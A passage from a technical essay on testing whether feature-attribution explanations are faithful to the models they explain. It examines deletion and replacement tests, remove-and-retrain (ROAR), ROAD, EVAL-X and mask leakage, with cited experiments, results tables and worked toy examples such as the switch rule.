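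This version of the objection is more useful because it identifies the test's flaw. Two networks with different starting weights could give the same output for every real X-ray but respond differently to a grey rectangle. A deletion test would measure each network's response accurately, but the difference between their scores would not reflect how they process real X-rays.

The choice of replacement has a large effect on accuracy. Hase and colleagues deleted the same randomly chosen words from texts in five ways and measured the accuracy of ten copies of each model. On one sentiment task, the language model BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate when they replaced the words with zeros than when they used the mask symbol. Only the replacement method differed, so it accounts for the whole gap.

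The same problem occurs with tabular data. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies would go by air rather than by truck or ship. Of the 47 features, 43 are yes/no indicators, 38 of them for the destination country. The deletion test replaced each deleted feature with its average. About one shipment in eight went to Nigeria, so deleting the Nigeria indicator sets it to roughly 0.125 (before rescaling), a value no real shipment can have.

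Replacing the five features that SHAP ranked highest changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. Balfaqih and Arief then repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data, so that every indicator was 0 or 1 rather than an impossible average. The changes were 19.3 and 5.9 points, so the impossible averages don't explain SHAP's advantage. But because each feature's value was drawn separately, an altered shipment could be bound for two countries at once, or for none.

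Beating a random ranking is also easy here. Most of the 47 features had little effect in any of the models, so five features picked at random usually included few important ones. An explainer could beat the random ranking while putting the leading features in the wrong order or leaving out the second most important one.

### Realistic replacements

The obvious remedy is to replace deleted features with values that fit the rest of the instance. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new version of the input without the content in question, and deletes an equal amount of random content for comparison. In the freight data, a tester could change the whole destination from Nigeria to Zambia instead of changing each indicator separately, which could create a shipment with two destinations.

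A realistic replacement can also restore the information that the tester meant to remove. Suppose the earlier model, which returns one yes/no feature and ignores another that matches it 90% of the time, receives an input where both features are 1. If the tester replaces the used feature with values drawn from the overall data, where 0 and 1 are equally common, the average output falls from 1 to 0.5. If the tester instead draws values from cases where the other feature is 1, the average output falls only to 0.9. The second method produces more realistic inputs, but the small fall makes the only feature the model uses look unimportant. The tester therefore faces the same choice that arises for explanations, between being true to the model and being true to the data.

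Hase and colleagues also tried filling gaps with plausible words from a language model and averaging the predictions. Accuracy was regularly more than ten points lower than with the best method. They take low accuracy as a sign that the inputs were unfamiliar to the model, but accuracy could also fall because a plausible new word can be evidence for a different label. If "terrible" replaces "wonderful" in a review, a model that understands both words should change its answer.

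No replacement for a deleted feature is neutral, so testers should at least report how their results change with the replacement they choose. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds of replacement for this reason. A single score can't show that an explainer does better than others with one replacement and worse with another.

### Fine-tuning a copy on random masks

Researchers can get the model used to altered inputs instead of making those inputs more natural. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a trained model on inputs with random parts missing. It uses the same fine-tuned model to test every explainer, so there is no need to train a new one each time.

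Fine-tuning removes at most a fixed share β of each input. The test then removes a random selection of the explainer's top features, also at most β of the input. For a 1,000-pixel image with β at 10%, the limit is 100 pixels, so a tester who wants to remove half of an explanation's 400 pixels can remove only 100. The score is the fall in accuracy, averaged over random selections and over the dataset. A companion score measures the fall when features outside the explanation are removed, where a small fall is good.

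To check whether the score works, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established explainers and mixed in more and more random noise. A sound score should rank the versions from least to most noisy. In the table, 1 means that the score put them in exactly the right order and −1 in exactly the reverse order, when the tester removed the top features from images:

| Dataset and original explainer | Ordinary deletion | F-Fidelity |
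|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary deletion mostly ranked noisier maps as better. When the researchers instead removed the features outside the explanation, ordinary deletion ranked all four sets of maps perfectly. So distribution shift can reverse the result of a deletion test but doesn't always, and a tester who runs only one version may not notice.

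F-Fidelity improves noise detection, but the experiment assumes that the original explanations were good and shows only that adding noise makes the score worse. A map that traced the outlines of objects without using the model might also score worse as noise covered the outlines. A more basic problem is that the fine-tuned model isn't the one that made the original prediction. It may have learned to rely on different features, so a hospital that still uses the original model can't assume that the score applies to that model.

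### Models trained to accept masks

A hospital can avoid that mismatch by deploying the mask-trained model and explaining its predictions. Hase and colleagues did this by adding a copy of every text, with most of its words removed, to each training batch. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

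The training also changed the explanations' scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points. The score of a search that tries random sets of words and keeps the best fell from 55.8 to 31.6. LIME therefore went from scoring below the search to scoring above it, although the gap between them was about as large as the statistical uncertainty both times. The high scores on ordinary models had come partly from how those models react to unfamiliar inputs.

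In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. Across 16 datasets, they found no loss of performance on complete texts. They also used a statistical test to compare the model's internal activations on masked texts with those on validation texts. Explainers don't choose words at random, so they ran the test on the masks that each explainer produced. With mask training, the masked inputs passed almost everywhere, although the test can only detect unfamiliar inputs, not prove that an input is familiar.

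They then compared nine ways of scoring words. For each, they masked the top-ranked words and measured how much more performance fell than with random masking. On a sentiment task, masking one word at a time scored 51.6, plain gradients 12.2, and one version of multiplying the input by the gradient −3.7, worse than random. A search for the most damaging order of masks scored highest, at 56.4. These results favour explainers that use masks, but so does the test, because those explainers measure nearly the same thing as it does and the search optimises the test score directly.

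After masking each batch of words, Madsen and colleagues compute a new relevance vector for the remaining words, because a word that duplicates a masked one could otherwise distort the result. With steps of 10%, the score for one text therefore depends on a series of vectors, while someone reading the explanation sees only the first. Madsen and colleagues note that the test works on a single text, but they report results for whole datasets.

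Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use masking from the start of training. Their eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked words, with the share of masked words varying from none to all. It scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. They say an explanation is faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone alters the input and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. Unlike ordinary language models, Steerling-8B meets the second condition for masked words. This extends deletion tests to a much larger model than the classifiers in the earlier experiments, but it doesn't help explain a model that somebody else has already trained.

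Mask training can also teach a model to use a backup feature that it doesn't use on complete inputs. For example, a model may rely on "excellent" in a complete review but learn to use "recommend" when "excellent" is missing. Masking "excellent" then barely changes the prediction, so the deletion test makes the word look unimportant even though the model relied on it.

Meeting the second condition doesn't guarantee the first either. Steerling-8B's relevance for a word is the change in the output score when a mask replaces that word alone. Imagine a mask-trained model that has learned the switch rule and treats a masked feature as an unknown coin flip. With all three features at 1, masking them one at a time gives relevances of 0 for S, 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Adding the relevances of S and A predicts that masking both will lower the output by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.25. The model was trained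 on such inputs, so distribution shift doesn't explain the difference. Finding the output without S and A requires masking both and running the model.

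## Retraining the model after removing or keeping top features

Mask training requires building the model differently from the start. Someone with an ordinary model can instead remove features throughout the dataset and train a new model on the result, so that inputs with missing features are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues call this test remove-and-retrain (ROAR). If an explainer finds the features that carry information about the label, a model trained without them should do badly.

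### How remove-and-retrain works

The test has five steps:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Run the explainer on every instance, in both the training and test sets, and rank each instance's features.
3. Replace the top-ranked share of each instance's features, such as 30%, with a fixed value. For images, this is the average of each colour channel.
4. Train a new model of the same design from scratch on the altered training set.
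5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

The lower the new model's accuracy, the better the explainer's score. Training twice on the same data produces slightly different models, so Hooker and colleagues repeat each training five times. They also include two controls that any explainer should beat because they don't use the model: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

In this procedure, each instance has its own mask. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses a version that takes less computation, averaging all the relevance vectors into one list and removing the same features from every instance. Under the switch rule, if an explainer always ranks the selected feature first (A when S is 1, B when S is 0), removing the top feature from each instance leaves S and the feature that doesn't affect that instance's label. A new model can then only guess, and is right 50% of the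 time. In the averaged list, A and B tie for first. If A is removed from every instance, the new model is right whenever S is 0 and half the time when S is 1, so its accuracy is 75%. An explainer that split the relevance equally between A and B in every instance would produce the same list and get the same score.

This version separates explainers poorly. Katakam compared five explainers on census and credit card data, and their scores differed by no more than about 2.5% on either dataset. The same five differed widely on synthetic data with known relevance for each instance. When features interacted, LIME put 63% of its relevance on pure noise features, compared with 40% for Katakam's own explainer. Averaging may be why the scores on the real datasets were so close. Those datasets may also have a few dominant features that any explainer would find.

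Hooker and colleagues first tried their test on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. They built each instance x from a random number z and set the label to 1 when z was positive:

x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10

Here a is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature, that are zero except for the four informative features. η is noise that all 16 features share in the proportions given by d, and ε is further noise. They then tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 and started removing the informative ones.

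ROAR therefore detects a ranking that is wrong about the data. But the test without retraining was partly right, because the original model does rely on the 12 features. They are suppressors, which that model uses to cancel the noise shared by the other four, so removing them damages it. A new model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, so an explainer that correctly reported the original model's use of the suppressors would get a worse ROAR score.

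Redundant features can also lower a faithful explainer's score. Suppose a model relies on a mark in the corner of each image, although the object in the middle predicts the label just as well. A faithful map highlights the corner. A new model trained without the corner uses the object instead and stays accurate, so the explainer scores badly. ROAR would rank this map below one that also highlighted the object, a possibility raised by a reviewer of the 2019 conference paper by Hooker and colleagues. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is a limitation, and they remove features in steps so that a sudden drop in accuracy can show when the last copy of the information has been removed. This helps a tester notice redundancy, but the faithful map still ranks lower.

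### Most explainers did no better than random

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs and on two smaller collections of birds and food. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets to cover the three collections, 18 explainers and variants, five levels of removal, and both the removing and keeping versions of the test. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700. Sarpong and Commey consider retraining one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, but note that the computation required has kept it to small-scale use.

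The random control shows how much retraining matters. On clean ImageNet photographs, the network was 76.68% accurate. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Retraining raised it to 63.53%, recovering 63 of the 76 points lost. At this level, a deletion test without retraining would therefore mostly measure how the network reacts to unfamiliar images.

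Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network) all did worse than the random ranking, on every dataset and at every level of removal. So did SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of 15 noisy copies of an image. The only variants that did far better than random were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 explanations before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

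These results suggest that common explainers are close to useless, but two details give reason to doubt the test. Squaring the basic explainers' values, without any averaging, made them perform slightly better than random. Squaring moves large negative values from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so the signs may have contributed to the poor results. Hooker and colleagues also noticed that the two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, but they left the reason for future work.

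### Mask leakage

A retrained model can also learn from the pattern of removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that detects whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explainer marks the object, and the tester replaces it with a fixed colour, but the position of the coloured patch still reveals the answer. The retrained model can therefore be perfectly accurate, in which case a correct explanation gets the worst possible score.

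Rong and colleagues separate this mask leakage from the information the test is meant to measure. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I be mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate the new model can be. The first term on the right is the information the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask, which is what the tester wants to know. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the removed pixels are easy to spot, the image shows the mask and the third term is zero.

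In the example, the object is equally likely to be on either side, so the label carries one bit of information. With a visible patch, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0, and the full bit is available to the new model. If the replacement blended into the background so well that nobody could locate it, the terms would be 0, 1 and 1. The total would be zero, so the new model would have to guess.

To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks without pixel values, made from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A tester can run this check on any explainer before trusting its retraining score.

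Leakage raises the retrained model's accuracy, which makes an explainer look worse when the tester removes its top features and better when the tester keeps them. Rong and colleagues found that the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked worst of four variants when they removed the most relevant pixels first, and best when they removed the least relevant pixels first. Across eight explainers, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders was −0.01, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none.

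Rong and colleagues' remedy, remove-and-debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels harder to spot by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values are calculated together. With ROAD, the correlation between the explainer rankings from the two removal orders, most relevant pixels first and least relevant first, rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with a correlation of 0.84 for the first order and 0.94 for the second. Rong and colleagues therefore leave out the retraining, which cuts the time for testing one explainer from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

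This is good evidence that leakage caused much of the disagreement between the two orders. It is weaker evidence that the new rankings are right, because a bias that affects both orders in the same way would also make them agree.

### Explainers that encode the prediction

Some explainers leak the label through their masks because their training rewards it. L2X and INVASE train two networks together. A selector takes the whole instance as input and selects which features to reveal, and a predictor predicts the label from those features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) shows that the selector can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of features. For images of handwritten digits, ten pixel positions are enough, one for each digit. L2X did almost exactly this when it revealed a single pixel of each image, and its predictor was 96.0% accurate.

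Retraining doesn't reveal whether an explainer has encoded the prediction in its choice of features, since a new model trained on the same masks can learn the same code. In a keep-and-retrain test, the single pixel selected by L2X would look like an excellent explanation.

Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator on random masks instead. Each feature has an even chance of being hidden, and the training maximises the average of

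log q(label | features left by a random mask)

where q is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. Random masks are unrelated to the label, so the evaluator has no code to learn. It has to judge the revealed values on their merits. The same idea gives a new explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor also trains on random masks. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor together.

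They also asked two radiologists to rank the four explainers on 50 chest X-rays, some showing an enlarged heart. The radiologists saw the four selections in random order, judged which gave enough information for a diagnosis, and could declare ties.

| Explainer | Digits: accuracy of its own predictor | Digits: accuracy under EVAL-X | X-rays: average rank from radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |
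| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |

For L2X, the evaluator did barely better than guessing among ten digits. REAL-X was bound to do well under EVAL-X because both rely on the same kind of training, so the radiologists' ranking is a useful separate check. The radiologists judged whether the visible parts of the X-ray would support a diagnosis. This is close to what EVAL-X measures, but their judgments don't show what any classifier used.

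Training the two networks together can also produce explanations that omit important features. Under the switch rule, for example, the selector can reveal only A when S is 1 and only B when S is 0. The predictor copies whichever value it receives and is always right, so S never appears in an explanation even though every label depends on it. Jethani and colleagues prove that leaving out features like S is the best solution for this kind of training. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When the level is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to a patient's risk of dying, but when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The explanations could list the right scan for each patient without ever mentioning troponin.

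EVAL-X is worse at detecting this omission. If S and A are both 1 and the selector reveals only A, the evaluator gives the label 1 a probability of 0.75, as in the earlier calculation, so it correctly predicts 1. Hiding S lowers the evaluator's confidence but not its accuracy. Experiments on synthetic data with a switch feature show the same pattern. In one dataset, REAL-X selected the switch in every instance and L2X in only 24%, but their accuracies under EVAL-X were 68.6% and 68.4%. A score that depends on the evaluator's probabilities separated them slightly better, at 0.774 and 0.742. Testers who use EVAL-X should therefore report more than accuracy.

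Even ordinary explainers can leak the label if they select evidence for one class. Suppose a review praises the acting and condemns the plot, and the model classifies it as positive. An explainer that selects evidence for "positive" will keep only the praise, and an evaluator given only the praise will be more confident than one given the whole review. In *Don't be fooled* (2023), evaluators predicted labels better from the features these explainers selected than from all the features. Errors in training the evaluator were too small to explain the gap, so the choice of features must have carried extra information. Explainers that used the model's probabilities for all classes showed no such leak.

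*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily someone can get a good EVAL-X score on purpose. It describes building explanations from the words most strongly associated with the predicted label, using the model only to get that label. On film reviews, ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, above the cutoff for detecting encoding. The score is valid because those words do carry information about the label, but EVAL-X can rank a simple word list above an explainer that examines the model.

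### Blurred maps score better

Hooker and colleagues noticed that their best explainers removed whole objects. Two reviewers of their paper asked whether ROAR favours coarse maps over fine ones, and suggested testing Grad-CAM. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR does favour coarse maps.

Their simplest experiment uses no explainer. They removed either randomly scattered pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from the bird photographs in CUB-200, and then retrained the model.

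| Share of image removed | Accuracy with scattered pixels removed | Accuracy with one block removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

ROAR would rank a random block far above random scattered pixels, even though neither mask contains any information about a model. This is because a large block can hide a bird completely, while scattered gaps leave enough surrounding pixels to recognise it. Whether a map does "better than random" therefore depends heavily on the kind of random mask, and comparing a smooth map with scattered pixels gives the map an advantage unrelated to the model.

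Song and colleagues also prove that an explanation can score better after losing all its information about the model. For example, suppose two features are independent coin flips and the label equals the first. The explanation is (2, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability, depending on which model or explainer produced it. The tester removes the top feature and trains a new model. The new model is right half the time without the first feature and always right without the second, so its accuracy averages 75%.

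If we replace both entries with their sum and subtract a tiny amount from the second, every explanation becomes (3, slightly less than 3), whatever the model or explainer. The tester then always removes the first feature, and accuracy falls to 50%. The score improves because the new explanation happens to match the data.

To test whether this happens with real explainers, Song and colleagues blurred relevance maps with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. The filter uses neither the image nor the model, so it can't add information about either. They made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Another smoothing filter improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. Grad-CAM's maps are already coarse, and the filters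 had no consistent effect on them. Without added blurring, the maps' smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between explainers, depending on the dataset and level of removal.

Despite these figures, blurring may have made the explanations more accurate. Processing can improve an estimate without adding information, as when someone corrects a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. If true relevance varies smoothly across an object, averaging neighbouring values could remove noise and bring a map closer to the truth. This argument doesn't apply to the random block, because neither random mask was an estimate of anything. Together, the experiments show that a tester can't tell from a better ROAR score whether an explainer has identified the relevant pixels more accurately or merely produced a smoother map.

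Song and colleagues still think ROAR is worth using, but they recommend reporting the smoothness of each explainer's maps alongside its score. That would help readers judge claims like the one in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which uses ROAR on CIFAR-10 to argue that its new explainer identifies discriminative features best. Removing the half of the pixels that this explainer ranked highest lowered accuracy to about 30%, the steepest fall of any explainer tested. To judge the claim, readers need to know how much of that fall an equally smooth random mask would have produced.

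### Negative relevance and keep-and-retrain

Squaring alone lifted the basic explainers above random, which smoothness doesn't explain. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute this to the signs of the relevance scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest relevance first, so it removes those that counted most strongly against the predicted class last. When ROAR has removed 90% of the pixels, those that remain may be some of the most informative in the image.

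A feature that supports a class can still have negative relevance for it. Classifiers usually give each class a raw score and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose three classes have raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, so the first class has a probability of 0.79. If a feature then adds 1 to the first class's score and 2 to each of the others, the scores become 3, 2 and 2, and the first class's probability falls to 0.58. A correct explanation of that probability gives the feature negative relevance, even though it raised the class's own score and may well be part of the object in the picture.

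Retraining makes such features even more useful. For example, a shape might appear in both kites and aeroplanes but be stronger evidence for aeroplanes. ROAR removes it from the aeroplane images, where its relevance is high, and leaves it in the kite images, where its relevance is negative. The shape then appears only with kites in the altered data, so a new model can use it to recognise kites.

One remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their relevance. Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain, in which the tester retrains the model on only the top-ranked features and higher accuracy is better. They argue that ROAR is too strict because it requires an explainer to find every feature that is useful for the task, including those the model never used. Keep-and-retrain tests only whether the top-ranked features are useful.

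The choice reverses the result for integrated gradients. The table gives accuracy after retraining on 10% of the pixels in three image datasets.

| Dataset | Random 10% kept | Lowest-ranked 10% kept (ROAR) | Highest-ranked 10% kept (keep-and-retrain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10 | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

Integrated gradients do worse than random on all three datasets under ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues had found on their own datasets. But under keep-and-retrain, integrated gradients do better than random on all three, and better than plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

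The sign problem gives good reason to distrust the ROAR result, but it doesn't establish the opposite result. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks retrained on either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels did much better than networks retrained on random pixels. Informative negative pixels would have this effect, but so would mask leakage, which raises an explainer's score in keep-and-retrain tests. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top features and found that the explainers' scores were too close together to be of much use. However, many of their explainers used squared values or variances, which are never negative, so their experiment wasn't a clean test of the same question.

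Cai and colleagues also reduce the computation by freezing all of the original network except its last layer, the classification head, and tuning that layer on the altered images. They use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes through it, so this takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining. They tune the layer once while keeping the top features and once while removing features by size, and use the area between the two accuracy curves as the score. A random ranking should score about zero.

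| Explainer | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | SwinT on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

On SwinT, a transformer-based image model, the performance of integrated gradients dropped almost to the level of random. Cai and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model's output may barely change along much of the path from the baseline to the image, so uninformative gradients dominate the average. Or the effects of different features may cancel out along the path. For example, with the function (x₁ − x₂)², a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the two features are equal all along the straight line from baseline to input, so every gradient is zero and both features get zero relevance. Adding noise moves the path off that line, which could explain why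 the smoothed version did well.

This account is plausible, and the smoothed version's score shows that the test can give a useful explainer a good score on SwinT. But when integrated gradients ranked first on the small datasets, Cai and colleagues took this as a sign that the test was sound, because theory had led them to expect it, yet they blamed the explainer rather than the test when integrated gradients failed on SwinT. The test also replaces removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients use, which gives that explainer an advantage over those without a baseline. Planted features would better show whether the test or the explainer is at fault.

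### Comparing a retraining test with planted features

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, combined the two approaches. Their retraining test, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of the ranking directly:

DiffROAR = accuracy after keeping the top k% − accuracy after keeping the bottom k%

Both accuracies come from newly trained models. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the lowest-ranked features were more informative than the highest-ranked. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, so the sign problem can't explain a bad result.

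The results depended on the model. For a simple network, gradients scored above zero on photographs of house numbers but were no better than random on pictures of clothing for most values of k. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores were negative whenever k was below 40%. Shah and colleagues also tested networks with adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Gradients from these networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and training against larger changes raised the scores further.

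To check this difference, they built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other a pattern of lines that is the same for both labels. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. A good map of discriminative pixels should therefore highlight only the digit. Gradients from adversarially trained networks did this, but those from ordinary networks highlighted both blocks.

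The fault seems to arise because the digit can appear in either place. When Shah and colleagues always put it at the top, gradients from ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit. They call the fault feature leakage, meaning that an instance's map marks places where other instances have their informative features. Feature leakage is a fault in the explanation, unlike mask leakage, which is a fault in the test.

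They also prove that feature leakage can occur in a simplified setting, using a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each instance has its signal in one of several possible blocks, and the data also include blocks that never contain the signal. For such data there is an optimal classifier, of the kind that training would tend towards, whose gradient is equally large in every block that could hold the signal and zero in the rest. The gradient therefore doesn't show which block holds the signal in a given instance.

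An ordinary network may be sensitive to small changes in the pattern block because it also has to detect digits that appear in that position. If so, the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity but is a poor guide to where the digit is. DiffROAR and BlockMNIST both test how well the gradient identifies discriminative features, so their agreement is evidence that DiffROAR measures this.

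Within those limits, this is the most direct evidence that a retraining test can rank explanations correctly. Explanations of adversarially trained networks scored better on DiffROAR with natural images, and they also did better in the test with planted digits. But both comparisons used one explainer on two kinds of network, and the gap between the networks was large. A developer choosing an explainer usually has to compare several explainers on one network, with smaller differences between them, so smoothness, signs and mask leakage can easily change the ranking.

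## Why a retraining score does not validate an individual explanation

Suppose the lender runs a retraining test on last year's applications, the explainer passes, and the lender assures the refused applicant that the reasons in the letter are right. That assurance depends on four assumptions that the test doesn't check. A result that holds on average over last year's applications must also hold for this applicant. The retrained model must have learned what the original model learned. The original model must have used the features that carry information about the label. And if the letter relies on the numbers or signs in the vector, a correct list of top features must guarantee that those numbers or signs are correct too.

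Researchers usually argue from faithfulness to a drop in performance. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), which applies ROAR to text, argues that if an importance measure is faithful, removing its top words and retraining should hurt performance more than removing random words. Sarpong and Commey argue the same way. The lender needs the converse, that an explainer is faithful if removing its top features and retraining hurts performance more, but this doesn't follow.

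In their 2025 review of evaluation methods, Dembinsky and colleagues warn that retraining tests "do not directly assess the original explanans for a specific instance". "Explanans" is their word for the explanation itself, such as a relevance vector. The tests measure how informative an explainer's selected features are on average, which the review considers valuable for comparing explainers. Retraining therefore measures fidelity only over a whole dataset, which *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the paper that introduced ROAD, calls "global fidelity", as distinct from "local fidelity" for a single instance.

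### Two explainers with the same average

The switch rule shows how much an average can hide about individual explanations. Its label equals A when S is 1 and B when S is 0. In this example, there are also seven noise features, N1 to N7, all ten features are independent coin flips, and the original model has learned the rule exactly. Explainer R names the two features the label depends on in each case, S and A when S is 1, and S and B when S is 0. Explainer W names S and B when S is 1, and S and A when S is 0. W is wrong on every instance because it always leaves out the feature whose value the model returns.

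Both explainers select S for every instance and A and B for half the instances each, so their averaged rankings are identical. Some testers remove or keep one fixed list of features for every instance. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on explaining models of linked data, describes ROAR in this form and calls it a global approach. If a tester keeps the top three features on the averaged list, the new model gets S, A and B and learns the rule perfectly, so R and W both score 100%.

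Comparing individual vectors with the global ranking wouldn't distinguish R from W either, because their vectors match the ranking equally well. Eck and colleagues made this comparison in their study of gut bacteria and found strong correlations, although the most important features varied widely between children.

Hooker and colleagues' version of the test does separate R from W, because it uses each instance's own ranking. Suppose the tester keeps each instance's top two features and replaces the rest with a value that marks them as missing. With R's choices, the new model receives S and the feature that S selects, which determine the label, so its accuracy is 100%. With W's choices, it receives S and a feature that has no bearing on the label, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

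Suppose an explainer works like R but returns W's vector for a random 10% of instances. Out of 1,000 instances, 900 have correct vectors, and the new model predicts all 900 labels correctly. It guesses the other 100 labels and gets about 50 right, so its accuracy is about 95%. An applicant whose label the new model predicted correctly can't tell whether their vector is one of the 900 correct ones or one of the 50 or so wrong ones.

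In this example, an incorrect prediction reveals a wrong vector only because the new model makes no other mistakes. Real models also fail on noisy labels and difficult cases, so an incorrect prediction doesn't show that the vector is wrong.

### Passing with noise features

An explainer can also score 100% by selecting only noise features. Suppose it selects N1 and N2 when the model's output is 1, and N3 and N4 when the output is 0. The new model can ignore the values and predict the label from which features remain. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) formally defines this problem, known as mask leakage. A selection leaks the label if someone who already knows the selected features' values would change their estimate of the label's probability on learning that the explainer selected those features. Here, the values of N1 and N2 leave the probability of a 1 at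 50%, but learning that the explainer selected them raises it to 100%.

Remove-and-retrain gives this explainer the worst possible score. Removing the noise features it selects leaves S, A and B in place, so accuracy after retraining stays at 100%. Removing the features R selects lowers accuracy to 50%.

Running both tests still doesn't catch every bad explainer. An explainer could always select N1 and the feature whose value the rule returns, but never S. If the tester keeps those two features, the new model copies the value of A or B, whichever is present, and is always right. If the tester removes them, the new model no longer has the answer and has to guess. This explainer gets the same perfect scores as R, even though all its vectors include a noise feature and omit the switch.

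| Explainer | Vectors that name the right pair | Accuracy, same top three kept for all | Accuracy, own top two kept | Accuracy, own top two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| W | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| R, with a random 10% from W | 90% | 100% | 95% | 55% |
| Signals the label with noise features | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Returned feature plus N1 | 0% | 75% | 100% | 50% |

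A tester who ran all three tests would notice something wrong with the last explainer, because its averaged list has N1 in place of S. Problems with the mixture of R and W would be harder to notice, because its scores are within five points of R's on every test, and with real data nobody would know that R's scores were possible.

### From the new model to the original one

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate isn't the one that produced the explanations. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed features were "very likely" informative to the original model.

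Suppose the original model is 90% accurate, and no model could exceed 60% without the removed features. Wherever those features' values made no difference to the original model's output, another model could give the same output without them. If that were true of more than 70% of instances, the other model would be right on more than 60%, because the original is wrong on only 10%. So the removed values must have mattered to the original model on at least 30% of instances.

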